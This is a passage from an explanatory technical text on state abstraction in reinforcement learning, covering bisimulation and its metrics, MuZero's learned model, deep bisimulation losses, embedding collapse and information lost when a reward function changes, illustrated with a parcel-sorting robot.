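We can do the same with s and s′ by giving t′ a code halfway between those of t₁ and t₂. This contradicts another theorem, in which Lehnert and Littman claim that when such a model has no errors, a linear function of the code gives the exact value of every policy that acts on the codes. Since t₁, t₂ and t′ have different codes, a policy can choose a in t₁ and b in t₂. It earns γ from s and γ/2 from s′, and no function of their shared code can give both values. The theorem is true for one-hot codes but needs another condition for real-valued codes. Neural networks usually produce real-valued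 codes, so accurate predictions of average codes and rewards are not enough to show that a network has kept what the agent needs.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Bisimulation compares one step at a time, while reward-indistinguishability compares whole lists of rewards. Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, examined whether adding more information to these lists could produce the same classes as bisimulation. They first added the states the agent visits. Two states are trajectory equivalent if, under every action sequence, each finite list of rewards and visited states has the same probability from both.

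They proved that trajectory-equivalent states are always bisimilar. Lists one step long are enough to show this, because two states with the same probability of each reward and of each next state also have the same probability of entering each class.

The reverse is false, as an example with four states, w, x, y and z, and a single action shows. Every move gives a reward of 1, so all four states are bisimilar. From w the agent moves to y or z with equal probability, and from x it always moves to z. The agent therefore visits y on its first move half the time from w and never from x, so w and x are not trajectory equivalent. Visiting y doesn't change any reward, but trajectory equivalence compares the identities of the states visited. Even two exact copies of a task would count as different if their states had different labels.

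Lists of rewards alone therefore merge too many states, and lists that also identify every state merge too few. Castro and colleagues tried a compromise in which the list gives only the group each visited state belongs to. They put states in the same group when every action gives the same distribution of immediate rewards. This version separates s from s′, since t₁, t₂ and t′ are in different groups. It always merges bisimilar states, but it also merges some states that are not bisimilar.

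Their example again has only one action. From each of two starting states, the agent is equally likely to get the rewards 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on or 0, 1, 2, 2 and so on. Chance settles which list it gets on the first move from one starting state and on the second move from the other. All the states the agent can reach on its first move pay 1, so they share a group and the lists look the same. Bisimulation separates the two starting states because the states they lead to have different futures. With one action, the timing doesn't affect the value. If the agent had to choose an action after the first move, finding out early could help, as it does in s.

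Castro and colleagues solve this by repeatedly regrouping the states according to the test's results and comparing trajectories again using the new groups. In the one-action example, the first regrouping separates the states reached on the first move, and the next separates the two starting states. No fixed number of repetitions is enough for every MDP, but they proved that the process reaches a fixed point, where regrouping changes nothing, and that the groups at this point are exactly the bisimulation classes.

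This gives another way to compute bisimulation. An agent could estimate the probabilities from sampled trajectories without knowing the transition function, although Castro and colleagues left this for future work. Their analysis covers only fixed action sequences, but they conjecture that a very similar one would work for policies that respond to the state.

### When the agent cannot see the state

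The values of s and s′ differ only because the agent can see whether it has landed in t₁ or t₂. If it saw only its rewards, it would have to guess, and both states would have value γ/2.

More generally, if an agent can respond only to its own past actions and rewards, every policy available to it earns the same from two reward-indistinguishable states. The agent sees the same first rewards with the same probabilities from both states and responds in the same way, then sees the same second rewards, and so on. Reward-indistinguishability is strict enough for this agent, but the test fails when an agent can respond to something that the list of rewards leaves out.

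Castro and colleagues prove a related result for partially observable MDPs, where the agent's observations may not identify the state. The agent keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and updates it after each observation. Two beliefs are trajectory equivalent if, for every action sequence, they give the same probability to each sequence of rewards and observations. They are strongly bisimilar if, for every action, they give the same probabilities of rewards and observations, and the updated beliefs after each observation are also strongly bisimilar.

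These two conditions are equivalent. The current belief, the action and the observation together determine the next belief, so comparing lists works as it does in a deterministic environment.

Castro and colleagues also consider a weaker kind of bisimulation, which requires equal chances of entering each class of beliefs but doesn't link the classes to particular observations. It can miss differences between beliefs. Suppose that from one belief the agent is equally likely to see a red light and then hear a bell, or to see a green light and then hear a buzzer. From another belief, the sounds are swapped. The chances of each light and each later class of beliefs are the same, so the two beliefs are equivalent under the weaker condition, even though red followed by the bell has probability ½ from the first belief and zero from the second.

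*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) uses bisimulation to group histories of the agent's experience, instead of states, when the agent can't see the full state.

### Measuring how different two states are

Under exact bisimulation, even a small difference in transition probabilities can prevent two states from being merged. Suppose that s⁺ is the same as s except that it leads to t₁ with probability 0.51 and to t₂ with probability 0.49. Then s and s⁺ are both worth 0.9, but they are not bisimilar. An agent that estimates probabilities from experience will almost never find two states whose estimates match exactly, so it would merge very few.

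Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance between states. In a slightly simpler form that they used in later work, the distance is:

d(s, t) = max [|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c K(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a))]

The maximum is over actions. The first term is the difference in immediate reward, and the second compares where the action leads from each state. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much future differences count. A common choice is c = γ. The 2004 version also multiplies the reward term by a constant, which rescales the distances.

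K is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is a hole of the same volume, K is the least total work needed to fill the hole, where moving a unit of sand from state u to state v takes d(u, v) units of work. The distance d therefore appears on both sides of the formula, just as the definition of bisimulation classes refers to the classes themselves. If we start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly, the distances converge to a unique solution. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

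We can calculate the distance between s and s′ with c = γ = 0.9, using average immediate rewards:

1. In t₁ the actions a and b pay 1 and 0, and in t′ they pay ½ each. The rewards differ by ½ for either action, and the episode then ends, so d(t₁, t′) = ½. By the same reasoning, d(t₂, t′) = ½.
2. From s, half the probability is on t₁ and half on t₂. From s′, it is all on t′. Moving each half to t′ costs ½ × ½, so K = ½.
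3. The immediate rewards in s and s′ are equal, so d(s, s′) = 0.9 × ½ = 0.45.

The distance between s and s⁺ is much smaller. The states t₁ and t₂ are at distance 1, and only 0.01 of the probability has to move between them, so d(s, s⁺) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

### Distance as a limit on differences in value

Ferns and colleagues prove that, when c is at least γ, the distance limits how much optimal values can differ:

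|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

For s and s′, the values are 0.9 and 0.45, so the difference is exactly 0.45 and the limit could not be lower.

The proof again uses value iteration. The estimates V₀ are all zero, so they meet the limit. Suppose the estimates Vₙ also meet it. Moving a unit of probability from state u to state v changes the expected value of the next state by at most d(u, v), so the two states' expected next values differ by at most K. Discounting this difference and adding the difference in immediate reward gives at most d(s, t), so the next estimates also meet the limit.

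Small differences in reward can build up over time. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2005) gives an example in which each state is a number between 0 and 1. One action gives a reward equal to the state's number and leaves the agent where it is. The other gives a reward of 1 minus that number and moves the agent to a random state. The distance between states x and y is |x − y|/(1 − c), so with c = 0.9 it is ten times the difference between their numbers. If the discount factor γ is also 0.9, the best plan from 0.90 or 0.91 is to stay there forever, which gives a value of 9 or 9.1. The immediate rewards differ by only 0.01, but the values differ by 0.1, which equals the distance between the two states.

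A small distance guarantees similar values, but states with similar values can still be far apart. In Lehnert and Littman's example, C is at distance 5 from both D and E when c = 0.9, because a difference of 0.5 recurs at every step. This puts A and B at distance 4.5, although their values are equal.

The distance also limits the error from merging states that are only roughly alike. Suppose every state in a class is within ε of some central state. Ferns and colleagues show that the merged class's optimal value then differs from each member's by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ is 0.9. They also give a sharper limit based on average distances, but it can still be loose. If we merge s and s′ with equal weights, the class is worth 0.675, 0.225 away from each state's true value. The sharper limit on this difference is 2.25, more than twice what the agent could ever earn.

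The distances take a lot of computation, because each update requires solving a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. In *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2006), the exact method took 41 seconds on a grid task with 36 states and γ = 0.9, and failed on one with 100 states. Estimating each distribution from ten sampled transitions worked on the larger grid. Where the two methods could be compared, merging states by the estimated distances gave almost the same accuracy as merging them by the exact ones. More recent methods, such as the one in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026), train a network so that distances between codes approximate a version of the metric for a particular policy.

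*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) extends the distance to states from two different MDPs with the same actions. The limit on differences in optimal value still holds.

### Matching different actions

The states t₁ and t₂ both have value 1, yet they are as far apart as two states in the counterexample can be. The distance is large because it compares each action with the same action in the other state, and the rewarding action is a in one state and b in the other.

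Taylor, Precup and Panangaden relax this requirement in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. Under their lax bisimulation, each action in one state must have a counterpart in the other with the same immediate reward and the same probability of entering each class, but the counterpart may be a different action. This merges t₁ and t₂. The corresponding distance is never larger than the original one and still bounds differences in optimal value.

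They test the idea on a cross-shaped grid with a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. No two of its 25 cells are bisimilar, because the direction towards the centre is different in each arm. With the lax distance, the number of groups quickly falls to six or seven as they raise the tolerance for merging. This is close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre, which has seven groups.

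The parcel robot's corridor has a similar symmetry. A heavy parcel in cell 2 is one step from its bin on the left, and a light parcel in cell 4 is one step from its bin on the right. If we match left in one state with right in the other, their rewards and later states match too. The six classes then become three, one for each distance to the correct bin. The robot still needs the parcel's weight to turn "towards the correct bin" into left or right.

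## How networks trained on reward come to merge states

The methods described so far find classes of states from known or estimated rewards and transitions. A neural network that learns from camera images has no list of states to compare, but it can still learn to represent states the same way when they yield the same rewards. Sometimes this is a side effect of training the network only to predict rewards and related quantities, which doesn't penalize it for ignoring other details. In other systems, the designer encourages it deliberately by adding a training objective derived from bisimulation.

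### What MuZero predicts

A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a loss. The loss measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Details of a state that don't affect any target can drop out of the network's internal representation without increasing the loss.

MuZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is a well-known example. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build it from three functions:

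- The representation function turns past observations, such as recent screens of a video game, into a code.
- The dynamics function takes a code and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next code.
- The prediction function takes a code and outputs a value and a policy, in the form of a probability for each action.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current situation once. It then searches possible action sequences by applying the dynamics function to codes, without predicting what the screen would look like.

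For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first situation, and runs the dynamics function for K steps with the actions the agent actually took. Schrittwieser and colleagues use K = 5. The loss adds up the errors over these steps:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The reward target is the reward the agent received at that step. In Atari games, the value target is the discounted sum of the next few rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows, and in board games it is the final result. The policy target is the share of the search that went to each action. The last term, the sum of the squared weights θ multiplied by a small constant c, discourages large weights.

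No term in the loss compares the code with the state. As Schrittwieser and colleagues point out, the code doesn't have to match the true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

Suppose MuZero controls the parcel robot and its code leaves out colour. A red parcel and a blue one of the same weight, in the same cell, earn the same rewards and have the same optimal value, so one prediction can be right for both. Their policy targets could differ only if the search treated the colours differently, for example by breaking ties between equally good actions differently. Leaving out weight instead causes errors, because going left from cell 2 earns 1 with a heavy parcel and 0 with a light one. If both are equally common, the best single prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. The loss therefore penalises merging heavy and light parcels but not red and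 blue ones.

If MuZero predicted rewards without error for every five-step action sequence, any two states with the same code would have to earn the same rewards over those steps. In the parcel corridor, every difference in reward appears within three steps, so MuZero could merge only reward-indistinguishable states there. In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game, so the next five rewards are zero from almost every position. The value and policy terms are then the main reason MuZero gives positions different codes.

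The value term also helps when outcomes depend on chance. Once the agent plays well, the value targets for s and s′, the reward-indistinguishable states in the earlier counterexample, are γ and γ/2, so giving both states the same code would produce an error. The original MuZero still handles chance poorly because its dynamics function predicts a single next code instead of several possible ones.

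MuZero played well even though its model was not trained to reproduce the screen. In Go, chess and shogi, it matched the superhuman level of AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in. It also outscored the previous best learning agent in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general account of models that keep only what planning needs. A model here is a reward function and a transition function that the agent plans with. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, a model produces the update

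T_π v(s) = E[R(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

where π chooses the action a and the model determines the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same update for every combination of the two.

Adding policies or functions to these sets leaves fewer models that qualify. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only the true model qualifies. One of those functions assigns 1 to red parcels and 0 to blue ones, so a model that gives the right update for every function must predict colour.

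*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the definition. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment. Many models can qualify, even when the set contains every policy. If colour never affects the value of the policies in the set, the model may get colour completely wrong, for example by having parcels change colour at every step. In a small grid task, one model let the agent move diagonally, which the real grid did not allow, but every policy still had the right value.

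Grimm and colleagues prove that if the set includes all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in such a model is also optimal in the environment.

Proper value equivalence is a looser requirement than reward-indistinguishability. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) relates it to the second kind of abstraction on Li and colleagues' list, which preserves all action values. A properly value-equivalent model can therefore treat two states alike when one yields a reward of 0.9 immediately and the other yields 0 and then 1, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.9. MuZero's reward term prevents this because it requires the model to predict the right reward at each step.

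MuZero also falls short of the theory in the range of policies it covers. Grimm and colleagues show that, under a smoothness assumption, reducing a simplified version of MuZero's loss also reduces the error in proper value equivalence, but only for the policy that generates the training data. The planning guarantee requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies. If the best policy is not covered, the model may undervalue it, and planning can then miss it. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing past policies and training the model to predict their values too, which raised the median score across the 57 Atari games.

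### Allowing a merge without forcing it

MuZero's error terms can all be zero whether or not the robot's code includes colour, so the loss allows the network to merge red and blue parcels but doesn't require it to. Before training, the weights are random, and some of them will respond to colour. If later layers learn to ignore that part of the code, the error terms provide no further reason to remove it. The penalty on large weights slightly favours removing it, because weights that don't improve any prediction can shrink without increasing the error. So does a small code, because colour then takes up space that could hold details that matter.

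The same problem affects some methods that aim at bisimulation directly. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, train an encoder φ together with a small model that works on codes. They use two losses for each state and action:

reward loss = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

transition loss = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

R̄ and P̄ are the model's predictions of the reward and the next code. φP is the actual distribution of the next state's code, and W is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because the transition loss compares whole distributions, it detects the difference between s and s′ that a comparison of average codes can miss. But Gelada and colleagues assumed deterministic transitions in their experiments, so W reduced to the distance between two codes.

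They prove that, for sufficiently smooth models, the bisimulation distance between two states is at most a constant times the distance between their codes, plus an error that vanishes when both losses are zero everywhere. When that error is small, states with nearly the same code must be nearly bisimilar. But bisimilar states can have very different codes. If the robot's code includes colour, both losses can still be zero, because the model can predict that the parcel stays the same colour.

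In one test by Gelada and colleagues, the network merged states that yield the same rewards. An agent earned rewards for running clockwise around a track, which it received as a 32-by-32-pixel image. In the harder version, there were four identical tracks, and the agent started on one at random and could not leave it. The learned code was almost the same for matching positions on all four tracks. The researchers were trying to recover the agent's two coordinates with a code of only two numbers, which left little room to record the track as well.

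They also added the two losses to an existing Atari agent and tested it on 60 games, with three training runs per game. Scores improved on nearly all the games. Predicting the next code helped more than reconstructing the current screen or predicting the next screen.

### Training the distances between codes

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* puts direct pressure on the network to merge bisimilar states. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, call their method deep bisimulation for control. It takes pairs of recorded states and trains the distance between their codes to equal an estimate of their bisimulation distance. For states i and j with codes zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

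J = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γW₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)))²

The first term is the distance between the codes, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The second is the difference between the rewards the agent received. The third compares the predicted distributions of the next code, using a variant of the Kantorovich distance with a simple formula for Gaussian distributions. During each update, training holds the codes in the third term fixed, so the first term moves towards a target set by the other two.

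This removes colour from the robot's code. If the robot makes the same move with a red and a blue parcel of the same weight in the same cell, the rewards are equal and the next two states again differ only in colour. If D is the largest distance between the codes of any such pair, every pair's target is at most 0.9D. If training reaches its targets, the largest distance shrinks to 0.9D, then 0.81D, and so on towards zero.

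Zhang and colleagues first describe two states as bisimilar if every action sequence produces the same probabilities of rewards from both. They then present the recursive definition as a more compact version. The two definitions differ when outcomes depend on chance, as s and s′ show, and the loss uses the recursive one.

The original bisimulation distance uses the action for which two states differ most. Deep bisimulation instead uses the actions the agent took, because searching over all actions is impractical when, for example, an action is a combination of joint forces. It therefore approximates an on-policy metric, introduced by Pablo Samuel Castro in 2020, which measures how much the outcomes from two states differ under the current policy.

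Zhang and colleagues tested deep bisimulation on simulated robots that the agent saw only through images. With plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing images generally did best. When they replaced the backgrounds with natural videos, deep bisimulation did substantially better than the alternatives. An agent trained with simple moving circles in the background also coped with the videos.

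They then tried motorway driving in a simulator with realistic images. The reward rose with progress along the road and fell with steering and the force of any collision. After 100,000 training steps, their agent drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 107 for an agent using DeepMDP's losses and 123 for one that learned directly from the images. But its crashes were harder than the DeepMDP agent's, with an average intensity of 2,673 against 1,958. The encoder gave similar codes to scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck.

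### Revised metrics and newer objectives

Averaging over the current policy can hide differences that the agent needs. For example, different actions earn a reward in states t₁ and t₂. If the policy chooses a and b with equal probability, both states yield an average reward of ½ before the episode ends, so the exact on-policy distance between them is zero. An agent that merged them could never learn to choose a in one and b in the other.

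Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection with a similar example. They replace the difference between average rewards with the average difference between rewards, choosing an action independently in each state. The distance between t₁ and t₂ is then ½, but the distance from t₁ to itself is also ½, so we can't distinguish the two states by this distance alone.

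The paper's training loss avoids the problem by comparing state-action pairs. Action a in t₁ is at distance 1 from action a in t₂ and at distance zero from itself. Training also adjusts the balance between immediate rewards and later differences, which earlier methods fixed in advance. The paper reports a significant improvement on simulated robot tasks when these changes were added to two existing methods.

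Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, introduce VIBES, a method that does not use distances. It trains the code to predict the reward, then checks whether the code has lost information that would help predict the next code. One network predicts the next code from the current code and action. A second network, the adversary, makes the same prediction from the full history of observations and actions. If the adversary predicts more accurately, the history contains useful information that the code lacks, and the encoder is penalised.

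Freed and colleagues prove that if perfect predictions are possible and the data cover all histories and actions, the best solutions merge only bisimilar histories. A code that kept the entire history would also meet this condition, so the objective, much like MuZero's, allows merging but doesn't require it. The pressure to discard details comes from the encoder, which limits how much information the code can carry by outputting a list of numbers with a fixed overall length and adding a small amount of random noise.

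They measured how much irrelevant detail the codes kept. In two tasks, a simulated robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, they found the five images from other episodes with the most similar codes and counted how many had the same background. If the codes ignored the background, about 1.1% would match. With VIBES, 8.0% matched on the cube task and 5.6% on the tap task, so its codes had discarded most of the background but not all. With DreamerV3, a leading method that learns by reconstructing images, about 41% matched on both tasks. DreamerV3 still scored at least as well as VIBES, but its network had about three times as many weights.

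Freed and colleagues also compared methods on six tasks with video backgrounds, changing robot colours and a moving camera. They tested each agent on videos it had not seen in training:

| Method | Average score over six tasks |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| HRSSM, an earlier method based on bisimulation | 599 |
| VIBES network trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
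| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| Deep bisimulation for control | 68 |

Deep bisimulation's success with video backgrounds in 2020 did not carry over to this harder test. VIBES had its largest lead on a task in which an arm reaches for a randomly placed target. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent can move and neglect the target, even though the target's position determines the reward. VIBES also gave similar codes to scenes that differed only in how far the arm and target had been rotated together. These scenes are bisimilar, since the same forces at the arm's joints earn the same rewards in each.

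A high score may not be due to the bisimulation loss. In deep bisimulation for control, errors in the agent's value estimates also adjust the encoder and may account for some of the benefit. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) designed a large comparison of five recent methods around this problem in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. They argue that earlier evaluations looked mainly at final scores and left the quality of the learned distances unclear. In one of their settings, only the distance loss trains the encoder, which isolates its effect.

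### Action sequences the agent rarely tries

Reward-indistinguishability compares two states under every action sequence, but a network trains mostly on the sequences its agent chooses. He and colleagues tested how much this matters for MuZero. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three tasks were deterministic.

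He and colleagues compared the discounted rewards that MuZero's model predicted for action sequences with the rewards those sequences would actually earn, starting from states the agents had encountered. They checked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. In all three tasks, the model's errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern appeared to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied. Even for the agent's own policy, the errors grew as the model predicted further ahead.

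Models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the policies that the same agents adopted later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An agent planning with its current model may therefore fail to recognise a better policy.

To test planning directly, He and colleagues replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model and removed the learned policy that normally guides the search. Planning then worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the learned policy, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was much smaller than with the true rules. In Breakout it did no better. The learned policy seems to help partly by keeping the search close to familiar sequences, where the model is more accurate.

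We would expect these errors if the encoder had merged states that differ only under action sequences the agent rarely tries. But the dynamics function could also cause them by mispredicting what follows from a good code, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

He and colleagues limit their conclusions to MuZero's original losses. Some variants add further targets, such as requiring the predicted next code to match the code of the state the agent actually reaches. He and colleagues suggest that richer targets like this may help the model generalise better when data are scarce. VIBES, which appeared three years later, trains its model to predict the next code in this way.

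### When rewards are sparse or constant

Deep bisimulation removes colour because distances shrink whenever rewards are equal. If the agent has received the same reward everywhere, it removes everything else too. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) call this embedding collapse in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*. They prove that the on-policy distance between any two states is at most the largest difference in expected immediate reward under the current policy, divided by 1 − γ, so every distance is zero when that difference is zero.

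For example, a parcel robot that has never made a correct delivery has received a reward of 0 in every state. The loss then pulls all its codes together, including those for heavy and light parcels. This is accurate for a policy that never earns a reward, since every state has a value of zero under it. But a robot that can't distinguish heavy parcels from light ones can't learn to sort them. The original bisimulation distance avoids this because it is computed over every action, including correct deliveries the robot hasn't made yet.

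The codes can also come too close together when rewards are merely rare. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that with deterministic transitions, the average distance between states equals the average difference in reward divided by 1 − γ. Suppose γ = 0.9 and each state the agent visits gives a reward of 1 or 0. The average distance is 5 if half of them give 1, but only about 0.2 if 1% do.

DeepMDP can have a similar problem. If every state has the same code, predicting the next code is trivial and the transition loss is zero. Gelada and colleagues found that training tended to reach this solution early. The reward loss eventually moved the network away from it, but would not do so if the reward were constant.

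Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong propose two remedies for collapse, one of which is to give the agent an extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly. The extra reward encourages exploration and creates differences in reward that keep the codes of different states apart. It should fade as the predictions improve.

The other remedy trains the network to infer the agent's action from two consecutive codes. The code then has to include what the agent's actions change, but it can still omit a background video. The parcel robot's code would keep the cell but not necessarily the parcel's weight, since moving left or right never changes the weight. The robot would still need some informative reward to learn that weight matters.

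They also address the opposite failure, in which the predicted codes drift ever further apart. They limit the size of every code, using the largest distance that the rewards allow.

In a version of Cart Pole that rewarded only a very narrow range of pole angles, deep bisimulation did poorly, while an agent with no bisimulation loss succeeded. Adding irrelevant random numbers to the observations made that agent fail too, but deep bisimulation with limited codes and the extra reward solved the task. This modified version also learned a sparse-reward task with video backgrounds, on which the original made no progress.

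*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* prevents collapse by replacing the observed rewards in the distance with random draws from a predicted reward distribution. The distribution always has some spread, so two draws usually differ, even when the true reward is zero everywhere. This guarantees a positive average distance, but the spread alone does not show which differences between states matter. If the spread is the same everywhere, it separates a red parcel from a blue one as much as a heavy one from a light one. The predictor's training target, the discounted sum of rewards over several steps, provides more useful information. Once the robot has made a few correct deliveries, this target can distinguish states several moves before the reward arrives.

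## What is lost when the reward function changes

An encoder that learned from one reward may merge states that a later reward treats differently. Suppose the parcel robot has learned to sort by weight, and its code holds only the cell and the weight. Its owner then decides to sort by colour, so the robot now gets a reward of 1 for a move that brings a red parcel into the left bin or a blue parcel into the right bin, and 0 for every other move.

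From cell 3, a robot that sees colour takes two steps to the correct bin and earns 0.9. A robot that doesn't see colour can't tell which bin is correct, just like the earlier robot whose code left out weight. Whichever bin it reaches is correct half the time, so its expected reward is at most 0.45. Choosing a bin at random doesn't help, because a random choice is also unrelated to the parcel's colour.

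The table gives the average reward from each starting cell, with weight and colour independent as before:

| Starting cell | Robot that sees colour | Best policy without colour | Old weight-sorting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.4525 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.4525 |

From cell 3, the old policy already earns as much reward as any policy using this code can. Retraining gains a little from cells 2 and 4, because the robot learns to use the nearest bin instead of carrying some parcels the length of the corridor.

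### Why training the later layers cannot help

Developers often freeze an encoder, which means they keep its weights fixed and train only the later layers on the new task. Those layers compute some function f of the code, so if φ(s) = φ(t), then f(φ(s)) = f(φ(t)). More layers, more data or a better learning algorithm can change f, but cannot make it give different outputs for the same input. The robot's best prediction of the reward for going left from cell 2 therefore stays at 0.5 for both colours, however long training continues.

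Copying an expert wouldn't help either. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) studies a "student" policy that learns to imitate a "teacher" with access to more information. If two states look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, the student can't match the teacher in both, so its imitation error stays above zero as long as it keeps encountering such states.

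Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, prove a general version for tasks in which a network must give the correct answer y for each input. If z is the code, the error rate of any rule that reads only z is at least

E[1 − max P(y | z)]

where the maximum is over possible answers. For the parcel robot, every code leaves red and blue equally likely, so it can't guess the colour with an error rate below ½.

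The limit would be lower if weight and colour were related. If 90% of heavy parcels were red and 90% of light ones blue, the robot could guess colour from weight and be wrong only 10% of the time. Its old policy would earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from cell 3, close to the 0.9 earned by a robot whose code includes colour. So the reward lost by dropping a detail depends on how well the rest of the code predicts that detail.

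### A harmful reward for every merged pair

We can construct a harmful reward for any two states s and t that share a code, as long as the agent has at least two actions, a and b. The new reward is 1 for taking a in s or b in t, and 0 for everything else. An agent that can tell the states apart earns 1 on its first step from either.

An agent that sees only the code must choose a with the same probability p in both states. Its expected reward on the first step is p from s and at most 1 − p from t. If the two starting states are equally likely, the average is at most ½, half the available reward. If s is more common, with probability q, the agent can do better by always choosing a, but it can't average more than q.

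This argument holds regardless of why the encoder merged the states, even if they were bisimilar under the old reward and merging them was safe at the time. So no representation that merges states is safe for every possible reward function. Many reward changes do no harm, though, such as doubling every reward. The constructed reward may also be one that nobody would want, for example if s and t differ only in the position of a cloud.

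A designer who can list the likely future tasks can work out which distinctions to keep. Meng and colleagues define the coarsest grouping that is enough for every task in a list, and prove that adding a task never makes that grouping coarser. For the parcel robot, sorting by weight and sorting by colour each need six classes, but a code that supports both tasks needs all 12.

### Outdated values, outdated policies and missing information

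An agent may do badly after the reward changes even if its code still contains everything it needs. Suppose the robot's code includes colour, but the robot has only sorted by weight. In cell 2 with a heavy blue parcel, it still estimates that going left is worth 1, though going left now earns nothing and going right is worth 0.81. Q-learning with the new reward will correct these outdated estimates.

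Many agents also have an actor, a separate network that chooses actions. The actor may keep sending the robot left for a while after the value estimates have changed, so its policy is outdated too. Missing information is a different problem, because more training on the same codes can't fix it:

| Problem | Robot in cell 2 with a heavy blue parcel | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated values | Estimates that left is worth 1 | Learning new values from the same codes |
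| Outdated policy | Goes left although its estimates now favour right | Training the actor on the same codes |
| Missing information | Can't tell the parcel from a heavy red one | A new encoder, or another source of information about colour |

An outdated policy can account for a large drop in performance. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that infers its reward from demonstrations, so the reward keeps changing as the robot learns. The policy fell behind the best plan for the current reward, and fell further behind the faster the reward changed. Early in training, the robot succeeded about 30 percentage points more often with its planner than with the policy alone. Once the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner.

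Agents that learn several tasks in a row can also lose a skill without losing the information behind it. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) describes a robot policy with a frozen encoder. After 25,000 updates to the actor on a new task, success on the original tasks fell from 92.5% to 7.5%, and with a different new task it fell to 6.9%. Because the encoder was frozen, its codes still held everything the old policy had used. There was only one run for each new task, but such a large drop leaves little doubt that changing the actor was enough to cause it.

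*The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) reports a similar split in agents that plan with a learned model. The agents forgot how to do one task, but the part of the network that predicts rewards still distinguished successful steps in that task from unrewarded ones. In three runs, the separation between them was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times what it had been just after the agents learned the task. The network probably kept this ability because the agents continued training on stored experience from old tasks.

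A network may also hold information that doesn't show in its output. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained 30 small networks to suppress one feature of their input while the encoder stayed frozen. The networks' ability to reproduce the feature fell from 0.795 to 0.540, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the output layer's old weights and bias returned the score to exactly 0.795.

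The usual way to check whether an encoder has lost information is to freeze it and train new layers on its output. But poor results may only mean that the information is hard to extract. Meng and colleagues compared image encoders that all had perfect accuracy on their original task. With only a few labelled examples of each new task, encoders from two training methods scored 0.641 and 0.604 on average. With all the available examples, the gap shrank from 0.037 to 0.003. The encoders therefore differed mostly in how many examples the new layers needed, and very little in what those layers could eventually learn.

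### Replacing the encoder or the data

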